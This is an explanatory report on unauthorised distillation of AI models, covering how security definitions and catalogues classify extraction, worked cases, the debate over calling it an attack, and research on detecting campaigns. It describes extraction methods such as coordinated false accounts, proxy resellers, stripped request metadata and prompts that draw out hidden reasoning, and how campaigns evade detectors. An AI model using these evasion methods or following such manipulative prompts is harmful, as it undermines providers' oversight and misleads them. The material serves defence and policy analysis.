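US law has a narrow and a broad definition of a security incident. The Homeland Security Act, under which CISA operates, defines an incident roughly as an event that, without lawful authority, jeopardises a computer system or the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the information on it. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, which governs federal agencies' own systems, also includes violations of "law, security policies, security procedures, or acceptable use policies". Neither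 act specifies how a private AI company should classify its cases. Unauthorised distillation easily fits the broad definition because it breaks a provider's usage rules. An employee lending a colleague a password fits it too, so the definition is little help in deciding which cases are urgent.

Google's position looks odd if a security incident must threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability. Google Threat Intelligence Group calls extraction an attack but accepts that it typically threatens none of these. The group adds that average users face little risk, and that the risk is mainly to model developers and service providers.

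Google is right that extraction doesn't compromise integrity, because it doesn't change the teacher's weights or the answers other users get. Even MiniMax's alleged attempt to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product would have affected only MiniMax's own sessions. The effect on availability is slightly less clear, because a large campaign takes up computing capacity that other customers could use. But providers cap how much each account can use, so a collector will probably reach its quota before causing an outage.

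Google's generalisation is wrong about confidentiality. The 2014 act defines confidentiality to include restrictions that protect proprietary information as well as personal privacy, and a provider imposes such a restriction when it shows customers a summary in place of the reasoning trace. The only extraction case that Google describes in detail was an attempt to get Gemini's full traces. If it had succeeded, it would have exposed traces that Google had decided to withhold. Ordinary answers are different because Google meant customers to have them.

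Reconstructed reasoning is harder to classify, because the provider would have to compare it with the hidden trace to know whether anything secret got out. Both US definitions cover imminent as well as actual harm, so a provider could reasonably treat a serious attempt as an incident without waiting for the comparison.

### What extraction harms instead

Most of the harm to the provider is commercial. The provider paid for the research and computing power, and a competitor gets some of the benefit for the price of the model's answers. This can also happen to companies much smaller than Google. Google's analysts give the example of a firm that tunes a model for financial analysis and a commercial rival that uses the model's answers to build a derivative product.

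The provider also loses control over who uses its work. A student model trained on Claude's answers can carry some of Claude's abilities into China, a market Anthropic has chosen to stay out of. For the US government, this matters more than lost revenue. CNAS argues that Chinese developers lock in gains with each generation of American models they distil, just as AI may be about to speed up AI research. It notes that MiniMax already describes its M2.7 model as the first to have assisted in its own training. The argument is serious, but the harm is to American policy. A response team can't find that harm in the logs, and it depends on how much the student gained.

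The White House also objects to distillation on safety grounds. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, Kratsios wrote in the April memorandum that foreign actors can't replicate the full capabilities of American models but can sell similar ones at a lower price, and that distillation lets them deliberately strip out security protocols. But any developer can train a model without safeguards, with or without Claude's outputs, so distillation adds to the danger only if the resulting model is more capable than the one the developer would have built anyway.

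The clearest breach of confidentiality in the published cases affected Moonshot's and Xiaomi's customers, not Anthropic or Google. According to Anthropic, these customers' own suppliers exposed their conversations to Claude. Anthropic has no contract with these people and may not know how to reach them, so an incident plan that covers only the provider's own customers will miss them.

Some security professionals outside the AI industry consider extraction a fairly remote concern. WaterISAC, which shares threat information among American water utilities, passed the September advisory on to its members with a note that it fell outside their usual concerns. But WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) also suggested that utilities ask AI vendors how they detect account abuse and data extraction. This response roughly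 fits Google's view of where the risk falls.

### How the existing catalogues classify extraction

Security teams usually classify a case by looking it up in a shared catalogue, so that colleagues at other companies know what they mean. At least three catalogues have an entry that covers extraction, and each classifies it differently.

MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of ways to attack AI systems. ATLAS groups techniques by tactic, meaning the attacker's aim at each stage. Its technique "Extract AI Model" involves repeatedly querying a model, collecting the outputs as a dataset and training a separate model to imitate the original, which closely matches unauthorised distillation. MITRE lists this technique under exfiltration, meaning getting data out, and has a separate entry for the theft of AI intellectual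 property under impact.

MITRE also publishes case studies, which include the campaigns against Claude. Their inclusion is limited support for calling them attacks, because MITRE aims to show defenders how techniques work and catalogues academic exercises as well as crimes. An older case study describes researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who copied commercial translation services by querying them and then published their work.

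The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists model extraction among privacy attacks in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, next to attempts to recover the training data. "Privacy" here includes the secrecy of the model. But NIST describes the extractor's goal as learning about the model's architecture and parameters. This fits the research that Tramèr and colleagues began in 2016, some of which recovered the parameters of simple models exactly. Alibaba's alleged campaign collected written reasoning, and nobody has suggested that it recovered Claude's parameters, so a provider that cites NIST for such a case is using the category more broadly than NIST describes it.

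OWASP, a foundation that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, included an entry called "Model Theft" in its original top ten for applications built on language models. In the 2025 edition it moved the subject into "Unbounded Consumption", which also covers overloading a service and running up someone's bill. The new entry includes "functional model replication", in which an attacker uses a model's outputs as synthetic data to train another. No other catalogue describes the published campaigns as closely. The move also reclassifies extraction from theft to a failure to limit how much a user can take. Limiting each user is practical advice for someone who runs a single application, but it is less useful to a provider facing a collector with 3,500 accounts, each within its limit.

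Providers also classify the people involved. Google's analysts give numbers to groups they can't yet identify, such as UNC6418, which used Gemini to look for email addresses that it then targeted in a phishing campaign. Anthropic uses GTG numbers in a similar way. The best-known is GTG-1002, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state and accused of using Claude Code for espionage in 2025. Numbers suit distillation campaigns because an analyst can follow a cluster of accounts for months before knowing who runs it. The numbers don't measure how serious the conduct is, but a company that receives one is listed alongside groups that are mostly spies and criminals.

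### The ATLAS mapping in the September advisory

The NSA, CISA and FBI used ATLAS to organise the conduct they described in September. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the government wants companies to treat distillation as adversary activity with a lifecycle rather than a business dispute. Pogorelec's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the ten tactics in the mapping: resource development, AI model access, execution, privilege escalation, defence evasion, discovery, AI attack staging, collection, exfiltration and impact.

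SecureWorld describes some of the conduct behind these headings. The agencies classify proxy resellers, or "transfer stations", as infrastructure and say they sell access at a fraction of the official price. Under model access, they describe accounts with similar registration and payment details that often switch between models and send thousands to millions of queries on a single topic. They treat prompts that get a model to narrate its reasoning as a jailbreak, the usual term for getting a model to ignore its restrictions. They also repeat Anthropic's February finding about how quickly MiniMax switched to a new Claude model, so at least part of the mapping is probably based on the providers' own disclosures.

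Some of the headings make the conduct sound more like a break-in than it was. Privilege escalation usually means gaining powers on a computer that the intruder shouldn't have, such as an administrator's, but MITRE also files jailbreaking under it. A collector who persuades Claude to write out its reasoning hasn't gained any powers over Anthropic's computers. The agencies' own mapping doesn't include hacking into a provider, because its ten tactics leave out initial access, persistence and credential access, which are MITRE's headings for getting into a victim's systems, staying there and stealing passwords.

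The agencies also described four techniques that they say ATLAS lacks. CISA's notice, which appears in Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*, calls them:

- premium subscription tier exploitation
- centralized request routing infrastructure
- automated request metadata sanitization
- systematic quota and cost optimization

SecureWorld explains that the first of these terms refers to the shared premium subscriptions, which also helped companies get around regional restrictions. The agencies single out StepFun for balancing sessions across a pool of employees' accounts. A central system gave developers one way to reach many models and providers, and it routed each request by price and remaining quota. Software automatically removed identifying information from requests. Pogorelec also puts transfer stations outside ATLAS,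 while SecureWorld puts them inside, perhaps because the agencies mention them in both places.

Apart from evading regional restrictions and usage limits, these are fairly ordinary things for a large business to do. A bank that uses four AI suppliers may well have a central router that picks the cheapest one, switches when a quota runs out and removes customers' names before sending requests. MITRE may have left such techniques out of ATLAS because they aren't attacks by themselves. They become suspicious when combined with false identities, or when the information removed is what the provider uses to enforce its rules. A security team should therefore be wary of treating any one of the four as proof of an attack.

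### Comparison with credential stuffing, scraping and stolen keys

Providers have dealt with other kinds of bulk abuse for years, and it's natural to borrow from that experience. Credential stuffing is the closest to extraction in technique. An attacker takes usernames and passwords leaked from one website and tries them in bulk on another, because many people reuse passwords. In 2023 someone used this method to get into about 14,000 accounts at the genetic testing company 23andMe, then used a feature that connects relatives to reach information about nearly 7 million people.

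| | Means of access | Main victim | Harm | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised distillation | Accounts that the collector opened, bought or shared, or a reseller | The provider | A competitor gains abilities; hidden reasoning may leak | Bans stop further collection, but the collector keeps the answers |
| Credential stuffing | Other people's reused passwords | The account holder | Theft of money or personal data | New passwords and a second login step |
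| Web scraping | Public pages or an ordinary account | The site and the people who wrote its content | Lost visitors, server load and loss of control over the content | Blocking, a login requirement or a licence |
| Stolen API keys | A paying customer's key | The customer who gets the bill | Unexpected charges | Cancelling the key |

Much of the comparison with credential stuffing holds. OWASP's handbook on automated threats to web applications lists credential stuffing, scraping and mass account creation together. They belong together because each abuses a function that works as designed, so there is no bug to fix. Extraction does the same. Its operators use software to send requests, spread them over many accounts so that none looks too busy, and use proxies so that no single network address stands out. A team that has dealt with credential stuffing will already know to look at groups of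 accounts, but a team used to investigating one customer at a time may not.

The comparison fails because the collector owns the accounts. Credential stuffing produces a surge of failed logins because most leaked passwords don't work, whereas a collector's logins all succeed. A code sent to the account holder's phone stops most password thieves, but the collector is the account holder and can enter it. The accounts may also be fully paid for, in which case no robbed user will complain, ask for a refund or confirm that something went wrong. In credential stuffing, providers can often rely on the real owner's complaint to decide whether the activity was legitimate, but in a distillation case they have to decide on their own.

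Web scraping, the automated copying of web pages, is a better comparison for the harm. Scrapers copy in bulk what a site offers one page at a time, and extraction does the same with a model's answers. The main difference is that web pages already exist before they are scraped, while a model has to generate each answer, at some cost to the provider. The comparison is awkward for AI companies because they are among the most active scrapers. In June 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic, alleging that Anthropic's bots had accessed the site more than 100,000 times after the company said it had stopped them. Few people would call that a cyberattack, and anyone who applies the word to ordinary paid queries has to explain why they are different.

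Using stolen API keys is clearly a security incident, whether the thief wants training data or a free chatbot. In 2024, researchers at the security company Sysdig found intruders using stolen cloud credentials to run language models, and estimated that the victim's bill could exceed $46,000 a day. A distillation campaign that uses stolen keys therefore includes an ordinary security incident, and the provider can respond to the theft before deciding how to classify the distillation.

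### Five worked cases

These comparisons suggest treating an extraction case as a security incident if the collector got access by deception or with someone else's credentials or money, or tried to obtain something the provider withholds. Otherwise it's a contract matter. Volume and commercial damage should affect how urgently the provider responds, but not how it classifies the case. The five cases below are invented, though the last two resemble campaigns Anthropic has described.

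| Case | How the collector got access | Withheld information | Classification | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A doctoral student saves 5,000 answers to train a small research model | Own account and real name | None | Possible breach of terms | The policy team, if anyone |
| A start-up buys 2 million answers to train a competing product | Company account, own payment card | None | Breach of contract | Lawyers and the account manager |
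| A company repeatedly prompts a model to reveal its hidden reasoning | Verified company account | Attempted or obtained | Security incident in one account | Security team, with lawyers |
| 800 accounts send one prompt template from a country that the provider doesn't serve | Invented names, valid payment cards | Possibly some | Security incident | Security team |
| A cluster of 3,000 accounts runs on stolen cards and stolen API keys | Other people's money and credentials | Possibly some | Security incident and fraud | Security and fraud teams, who also warn the owners of the keys |

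The start-up's treatment is the most uncomfortable result. The start-up may do the provider more commercial damage than the company that went after hidden reasoning, yet it gets a lawyer's letter instead of the security investigation that company faces. A provider could reasonably object that it cares more about its losses than about its customers' honesty. But a rule based on losses depends on what the customer did with the answers, which the provider's logs usually don't show, whereas the provider can check how the customer registered and paid.

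The student's conduct would also meet the rule if the student opened 40 accounts under false names after reaching a usage limit, even if the dataset were still small. A provider can classify this as an incident without treating it as espionage. A sensible provider would give it low priority and perhaps just send a warning.

A testing company that runs a large set of exam questions through a new model can look very much like a collector, and SecureWorld notes that heuristics can misclassify either one. Security teams distinguish an event, which is anything they observe, from an incident, which is an event they have judged harmful. Two million similar prompts are an event, so a provider can investigate them at once, preserve the logs and ask the customer what the prompts are for without accusing anyone of an attack.

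### The dispute over the word "attack"

The critics' basic objection is that distillation is ordinary practice. A customer pays the advertised price for answers, which the customer owns under several providers' terms, and then trains a model on them using a technique that Google's own researchers helped to popularise. Toner told the Senate that distillation "is not inherently nefarious", and CyberScoop notes that developers often distil other companies' systems. If the same act counts as research at a Californian university but as an attack at a Hangzhou office, the distinction seems to rest on nationality, or perhaps size, rather than on a security concept.

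The US agencies accept distillation as a technique but object to the conduct around it. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* identifies the alleged abuse as coordinated extraction, misused accounts and proxies. This distinction works for a campaign run through thousands of false identities. It doesn't fit Google Threat Intelligence Group's definition of an extraction attack, which begins with legitimate access and so covers a start-up that paid with its own card. The agencies also departed from it themselves when they included GPT-oss-20b, which anyone may download and distil, among the models that Moonshot used.

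Critics also say that the label "attack" serves the people who use it. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) that American companies chose lobbying over lawsuits because neither country's law gives them a clear basis for a claim. On this view, calling extraction an attack helps providers where a legal argument can't. They would have to pursue a broken contract at their own expense, but an attack on American industry brings in the NSA and possibly the Treasury. According to KEYT, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over "covert, industrial-scale distillation attacks that cross the line into IP theft". The timing added to the suspicion, since the advisory appeared in the same month as planned talks between President Trump and Xi Jinping, which the Associated Press (2026) reported were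 likely to cover AI governance.

China's foreign ministry rejected the advisory the next day as false accusation and slander, and attributed the country's progress in AI to its own innovation. The Japanese security writer 三村 (2026) reports this denial in *米政府、中国AI企業6社の「産業規模の蒸留」を名指し DeepSeek・Moonshot・Alibabaなど* and notes that the agencies announced no sanctions or export bans, didn't publish the raw access logs behind their attributions, and didn't allege that Beijing directed the campaigns. SecureWorld describes Beijing's awareness of the campaigns as an inference for which the agencies give no direct evidence. The word "attack" can easily suggest a state operation, which the agencies haven't accused China of conducting.

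The accusers can reply that an accusation may be true even if the company making it stands to profit, just as a bank's report of a robbery isn't dismissed because the bank wants its money back. Kratsios put the case more bluntly in the April memorandum, writing that there is "nothing innovative" about systematically extracting and copying what American industry has made. The accusers' financial interest is a good reason to ask for the logs, but if thousands of accounts were opened in false names as described, it is not a reason to dismiss that evidence.

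The hardest objection for the providers to answer is that they apply a double standard. They trained their models on books, journalism, code and conversations that other people wrote, mostly without asking, and CyberScoop points out that they are being sued for it. Many of those writers had also published terms forbidding the use. When they complained, AI companies told them that a model learns from text much as a reader does, and that learning isn't theft. Now Anthropic calls it an attack when a Chinese company's model learns from Claude's text, and a writer might fairly ask why copying became a security threat only once AI companies' own output was copied.

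In the copyright cases, AI companies have argued that training turns books into something new that doesn't replace them. A student model, by contrast, competes directly with its teacher. This distinction has some merit, because a person who wants a novel won't usually settle for a chatbot, while a programmer who can get most of Claude's ability from a cheaper model may well switch. It's less convincing to a translator or an illustrator who has lost work to a model trained on translations or illustrations. Writers also have a stronger legal position than AI companies in one respect, since copyright protects their books and may not protect a model's answers at all.

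Providers have a stronger argument when they object to how the collector got the material. In June 2025 a federal judge, William Alsup, ruled in a case that authors had brought against Anthropic that training on their books was fair use, but downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library was not. By the same reasoning, the offence in distillation would be the use of false accounts, not the training. The argument is awkward for Anthropic, though, because Alsup found that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, and that September it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

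## Detecting extraction in ordinary traffic

A provider has to find an extraction campaign before it can classify it, but the campaign's requests are mixed in with everyone else's, and most of them look harmless. For example, Anthropic has published an approximation of a prompt it saw in bulk, which tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give insights "grounded in real data and supported by complete and transparent reasoning". A marketing manager could easily write the same prompt, so banning everyone who sent it would mostly remove legitimate users.

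The collectors revealed themselves by sending variations of the prompt tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow ability. Strangers seldom write the same paragraph, so a repeated template is good evidence that the accounts have something in common, but it isn't by itself evidence of distillation. A popular programming tool may add the same instructions to every user's request, and a prompt in an online course can reach thousands of students in a week. Anthropic therefore also considers whether the requests concentrate on a few subjects and whether the answers would be especially valuable for training a model.

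### Four kinds of signal

CNAS sorts the available evidence into prompt, identity, network and behavioural signals. Each has innocent explanations.

| Signal | What the provider examines | Examples of indicators | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The text of requests and answers | Repeated templates; requests to write out reasoning; bulk grading | One company's software sends the same template for all its users |
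| Identity | Who holds the account and who pays | Shared payment methods; very new accounts; resold credentials | One finance department pays for many teams |
| Network | Where requests come from | A location that doesn't match the registered address; anonymising services | Staff travel, or work through a company's private network |
| Behaviour | How use develops over time | Maximum use from the first day; round-the-clock use; synchronised timing; a sudden switch to a new model | Automated jobs run overnight |

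The categories overlap. The wording of a template is a prompt signal, but its spread across hundreds of accounts is a behavioural one.

In September the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended watching for new accounts that immediately run at their maximum usage. A new business customer usually sends some test requests and builds a product before its usage grows, while a collector who has done this before can reach the account's limit within an hour. The agencies also suggested comparing usage with the type of subscription and looking for throughput at the scale of a large enterprise. If a personal subscription produces as much text as a mid-sized company's software, a program or several people are probably using it.

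Round-the-clock use is weaker evidence of extraction than it seems. At the peak of the Alibaba campaign, the average account made about 850 exchanges a day, or one every 100 seconds if they were spread evenly over 24 hours. Nobody types at that rate all night, but a programmer who leaves a coding agent running on a large task can exceed it without knowing.

Resellers and routing services can obscure identity, network and behavioural signals, but CNAS points out that they can't hide the prompt, because the model needs it to produce an answer. Prompts are therefore the evidence most likely to remain available, although a provider may not see those sent to its model through another company's cloud.

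### Testing accounts one at a time

The oldest approach is to test each account separately. PRADA, a detector that Mika Juuti and colleagues published in 2019, looked for unnatural spacing between one customer's successive queries and worked well on image classifiers. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) applied PRADA's original procedure to text in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*. It flagged 51.6% of ordinary users' query streams and 49.0% of collectors', which is about as accurate as random guessing.

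Extraction would still be hard to detect, even with a better detector, if the collector used enough accounts. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, simulated campaigns inside WildChat, a public log of real conversations with ChatGPT. Each campaign spread about 1,640 queries a week across 50 accounts, or roughly 33 per account, which matched a typical user in the log. The tests that examined accounts individually caught these campaigns in at most 1% of weeks.

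### Testing clusters

A provider can instead look for clusters of related accounts and judge each cluster as a whole. Linking accounts is fairly easy when they share a payment card or network address. Khilar studied the harder case, in which the provider has only the queries.

The method turns each account's queries for the week into a numerical fingerprint of its topics and adjusts for what was normal over the previous four weeks. It then looks for a group of accounts whose fingerprints deviate in the same direction. The most effective version ignores how far each account deviates, because a user who asks only about chess can deviate more than any account in a campaign.

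Khilar tested the finished system on 17 weeks of conversations not used to design it. It caught campaigns built from standard training datasets in 86–100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. When the collectors' accounts also sent ordinary requests, the most effective version still caught 50–96%.

An alarm exposes only part of the campaign, though. In earlier tests, 94–100% of the accounts that one version of the detector flagged belonged to the campaign, but they made up only 12–31% of its accounts, so the provider still has to find the rest.

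Timing can help detect extraction. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) examined when each request arrived and when its answer finished. A collector's software usually runs a fixed number of workers. Each worker sends a request, waits for the answer, then sends the next from whichever account the software picks.

Suppose eight workers share 40 accounts and never pause. If no account handles two requests at once, exactly eight accounts are busy at every moment. Forty unrelated customers who are each busy a fifth of the time also average eight, but their number would wander between roughly 3 and 13. Khilar measures the difference with a ratio:

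$$R = \frac{\text{variance of the total number of requests in progress}}{\text{sum of the variances for each account}}$$

*R* is about 1 for unrelated customers, because their activity rises and falls independently. It is 0 in the example with eight workers that never pause, because whenever one account goes quiet another becomes busy. Real workers do pause, so their ratio falls between 0 and 1. Other patterns in the timestamps can reveal the order in which the software moves through its accounts.

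Khilar gave the system a fifth of the accounts in a group and asked it to rank the rest. Using 20 minutes of traffic, the system ranked a random member of the group above a random outsider 92–100% of the time for several common kinds of account-sharing software. Some of these tests used records from a commercial hosting service with up to 3,069 real accounts. The system also found two real groups of 46 and 56 accounts in those records that seemed to be forwarding requests through shared software.

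The method works much better when it starts from a list of known suspects. Without one, a search of the hosting service's records failed to find the simulated campaigns that Khilar had inserted, and some ways of organising a campaign leave no usable trace in the timing. The method also can't identify a motive. Khilar included a legitimate company that spread its work over ten of its own API keys, and concedes that the company "looks exactly like a campaign".

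### Testing a window of traffic

In a third approach, Liu, Guo and Dong take a batch of requests from a short period, called a window, and test whether its overall mix of queries looks normal. The window can come from one account, a group of accounts or the whole service, so the provider doesn't have to decide which accounts belong together.

An encoder, a small language model, first turns each query into a list of numbers so that queries with similar meanings get similar numbers. The detector then compares the window with a batch of past queries that the provider believes to be ordinary. It uses a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For *m* ordinary queries *x* and *n* new queries *y*, the squared statistic is

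$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(y_i,y_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)$$

where *k* scores the similarity of two queries. In words, it is the average similarity within the ordinary batch, plus the average similarity within the new window, minus twice the average similarity between them. If all three averages are 0.20, the result is 0.20 + 0.20 − 0.40 = 0, and the window looks normal. If the new queries resemble one another more (0.30) and the ordinary ones less (0.15), the result is 0.20 + 0.30 − 0.30 = 0.20.

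The researchers set the alarm threshold without using any examples of extraction. They compared ordinary batches with each other 1,000 times and took the value that 95% of the results fell below. This threshold should produce false alarms about 5% of the time, and it did when they compared each new window with a single ordinary batch. Averaging the comparison over 20 batches removed much of the random variation and cut the false alarm rate to 0.3%.

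The researchers tested the detector on 14 pairings of extraction queries with ordinary ones, using windows of 1,500 queries. The extraction queries came from four published methods and included generated medical questions, reading-comprehension questions wrapped in a template, and Wikipedia text. To imitate a campaign hidden in other traffic, the researchers replaced only part of each ordinary window with extraction queries.

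| Extraction queries in the window | Windows caught, average of 14 pairings | Windows caught, hardest pairing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (75 queries) | 59.0% | 4.0% |
| 10% (150 queries) | 93.7% | 51.3% |
| 25% (375 queries) | 100% | 100% |
| 50% (750 queries) | 100% | 100% |
| 100% (1,500 queries) | 100% | 100% |

Detection rates varied widely around these averages. The detector caught the templated questions every time, even when they made up only 5% of a window. In the hardest pairing, the extraction queries came from Wikipedia and the ordinary ones were yes-or-no reading questions, and the detector missed nearly every window with that share of extraction. Window size also mattered. In five of the pairings, the detector caught a 5% share of extraction 74.4% of the time in windows of 1,500 queries, but only 1.2% of the time in windows of 100, where five extraction queries are too few to shift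 an average.

These are good results for such a simple method, but the ordinary traffic was unusually uniform. In 13 of the 14 pairings, it came from research datasets of material such as film reviews, news articles and reading questions. Only the medical pairing used real conversations with a chatbot. A commercial service receives all of these kinds of traffic at once, along with homework, computer code and questions about current news.

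The detector also depends on a clean sample of past traffic. When the researchers let extraction queries make up 5% of that sample, the false alarm rate rose to 62.7%, because ordinary windows no longer matched it. At 10% contamination the rate was 93.9%, and the detector caught none of the windows in which 10% of queries were extraction, because they looked normal compared with the sample. A provider that has unknowingly served an extraction campaign for months could have this problem from the day it installs the detector.

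The method did less well in two later tests. Khilar ran it on the WildChat conversations, with a threshold meant to allow false alarms in 1% of weeks. It caught 60% of campaigns that used generated maths questions and 32% of those that used generated coding questions, but it also raised alarms in 11.6% of weeks without a campaign.

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector against two ways of choosing queries. The detector caught every batch from a method that generated questions with templates and follow-ups, but none from a method that drew on a fixed pool made up mostly of real users' prompts. Each batch contained only 50 queries, which may have put the detector at a disadvantage. It raised no false alarms, but it was checked on only four ordinary batches. A detector that wrongly flags 20% of ordinary batches would still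 have about a 40% chance of flagging none of the four.

The results suggest that the method detects unusual mixtures of queries, which is useful when a campaign's queries are unusual. It probably won't find a campaign by sampling a whole service's traffic. If a provider handles a billion requests a day, a campaign of 3 million a day, about the Alibaba peak, would contribute four or five requests to an average window of 1,500, and the detector struggled with 75. The provider would first have to narrow down the traffic, for instance to accounts that share a payment method.

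### Ordinary users also coordinate

Any detector that looks for coordinated groups will find some innocent ones. A homework deadline sends hundreds of students to the same problems, and a company's scripts send templated prompts from several accounts. Khilar argues that a campaign is visible only if it stands out more than the most distinctive innocent group of the same week.

There is a simple mathematical limit behind this. Suppose that in one week out of ten, an innocent group sends queries with exactly the same statistical pattern as a campaign. If a test would catch the campaign with probability *β*, it would also flag that innocent group with probability *β*. False alarms would then occur in at least *β*/10 of weeks. A provider that tolerates false alarms in 1% of weeks can therefore catch the campaign at most 10% of the time. In general,

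$$\beta \leq \frac{\alpha}{\pi}$$

where *α* is the tolerated rate of false alarms and *π* is the chance that such a group appears in a given week. A cleverer algorithm can't get around the limit. The provider needs another kind of evidence, such as payment records, in which the two groups differ.

Relayed traffic may be the extreme case of extraction that resembles ordinary use. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot forwarded its customers' requests to Claude. If so, those prompts came from people with real problems, and a monitor that checks only prompts may be unable to tell them from those of Anthropic's own customers.

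Collectors who blend in with ordinary traffic seem to get less useful training data. Khilar trained a small student model on each simulated campaign's answers and measured how much it improved at school maths. The campaigns that escaped every detector produced at most 42% of the improvement that an easily detected campaign did. The student had only 360 million parameters and learned from 3,000 answers, so the reduction could be quite different for a company with millions of answers and a much larger model.

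The more serious problem is that collectors may control too small a share of accounts to be detected reliably. In Khilar's successful tests, they controlled 14–50% of the accounts under observation. When their share fell to 2.5% or less, no detector caught campaigns reliably while keeping false alarms low. The share could easily be much smaller on a large commercial service.

### A base-rate example

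Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when the thing being detected is rare enough. Suppose 25,000 of a provider's 10 million accounts are fraudulent. The total is invented, but Anthropic reported close to 25,000 accounts in both February and June. The fraudulent share is then 0.25%, a tenth of the share at which Khilar's detectors stopped being usable.

The provider has a prompt test that catches 90% of fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 0.5% of legitimate ones. It correctly flags 22,500 accounts. But there are 9,975,000 legitimate accounts, and 0.5% of them is 49,875. Of the 72,375 flagged accounts, only 31% are fraudulent:

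$$\frac{22{,}500}{22{,}500 + 49{,}875} \approx 0.31$$

The provider could add a payment test that catches 80% of fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 2% of legitimate ones. If the two tests err independently, flagging only the accounts that fail both flags 18,000 fraudulent accounts and about 998 legitimate ones, so about 95% of flags are correct. But the provider then catches only 72% of the fraudulent accounts and misses 7,000.

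| Rule for flagging an account | Fraudulent accounts flagged | Legitimate accounts flagged | Flags that are right | Fraudulent accounts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the prompt test | 22,500 | 49,875 | 31% | 90% |
| Fails both tests, if independent | 18,000 | 998 | 95% | 72% |
| Fails either test, if independent | 24,500 | 248,378 | 9% | 98% |
| Fails both tests, if 30% of the prompt test's false alarms also fail the payment test | 18,000 | 14,963 | 55% | 72% |

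The 95% figure assumes that a legitimate customer who fails the prompt test is no more likely than anyone else to fail the payment test. This is doubtful, because one project can cause both failures. For example, a university laboratory that sends thousands of templated questions may well do so from ten accounts on one grant's payment card. If 30% of the legitimate accounts that failed the prompt test also failed the payment test, instead of 2%, only 55% of flags would be right.

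The two tests may not be independent for fraudulent accounts either, since a collector careless enough to repeat templates might also reuse payment cards. That could raise the share of these accounts caught by both tests somewhat, to at most 80%, but the accounts that escaped would tend to belong to the most capable collectors, who avoid both mistakes.

A provider can tolerate a high share of false alarms if a flag only leads to a closer look, but they are a much bigger problem if a flag closes the account automatically.

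### Legitimate users who look like collectors

Some customers will fail these tests again and again because their normal work resembles extraction.

A company that evaluates a model on its release day can produce repeated templates, maximum use from the first day and a rapid switch to a new model. Khilar simulated innocent groups that ran GSM8K, a standard set of school maths problems, from three or ten accounts. These groups set off the detector in 79–80% of weeks, about as often as distillation did.

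Safety researchers studying when a model refuses a request may send hundreds of slightly different versions of the same prompt. Those studying how honestly a model explains itself will repeatedly ask for its reasoning. Anthropic has built a detector for prompts that draw out reasoning for use as training data, and such research could involve very similar prompts.

A large firm's identity, network and behavioural signals can all suggest a cluster. A bank, for example, may have 40 teams using separate keys but sharing one payment method and network connection, with software that spreads requests among the keys. The provider can usually clear up the confusion quickly, because a customer that size tends to have a contract and a named contact. A ten-person start-up with the same arrangement may have neither.

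Synthetic data is artificial material that stands in for real records. A firm that writes hospital software might ask a model for 50,000 fictional patient histories to test its database without exposing anyone's medical details. The firm needs a fixed template and plenty of variety, much like someone collecting outputs to train a student model. The prompts don't show which purpose the histories will serve.

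A provider could ask these customers to register their projects in advance. This would help with organisations that plan their work and are willing to describe it, but it wouldn't suit an evaluator who needs to test the service as an ordinary customer experiences it. A collector could also register a false project.

### What providers have published about errors

In February, Anthropic said its detection systems included several classifiers, behavioural fingerprinting tools and tools that find coordinated accounts, but it gave no error rates. Khilar's timing study cites one provider's later claim that its classifiers ban tens of thousands of distillation accounts, often within two hours of the start of a campaign, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%.

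That would be a very good rate. In the base-rate example, a prompt test that wrongly flagged 0.1% of legitimate accounts would produce 9,975 false alarms instead of 49,875, and about 69% of its flags would be right. But the comparison assumes that the provider calculated its rate as a share of all legitimate accounts. Khilar doesn't say whether it did, or how it established that a banned customer was innocent. If the provider counted only successful appeals, it would have treated every innocent customer who gave up and moved to a competitor as correctly banned.

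Providers don't appear to have published how many campaigns they miss, or separate error rates for researchers, small companies or customers in different countries. They can't count campaigns they never noticed, but they could simulate campaigns on their own services, as Khilar did with public data, and report how many their systems detect.

A low overall false-positive rate can hide a high rate for a small group. If 10,000 of the legitimate accounts in the example belong to evaluators and the provider wrongly flags one in five of them, those 2,000 mistakes would add only 0.02 percentage points to the overall rate.

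## Estimating what a campaign took

A provider that has found a campaign can count the exchanges, but the count doesn't show how much the collector gained. The usual next step is to convert exchanges into tokens. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, did this in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in Interconnects in response to Anthropic's February accusations. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gave a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax.

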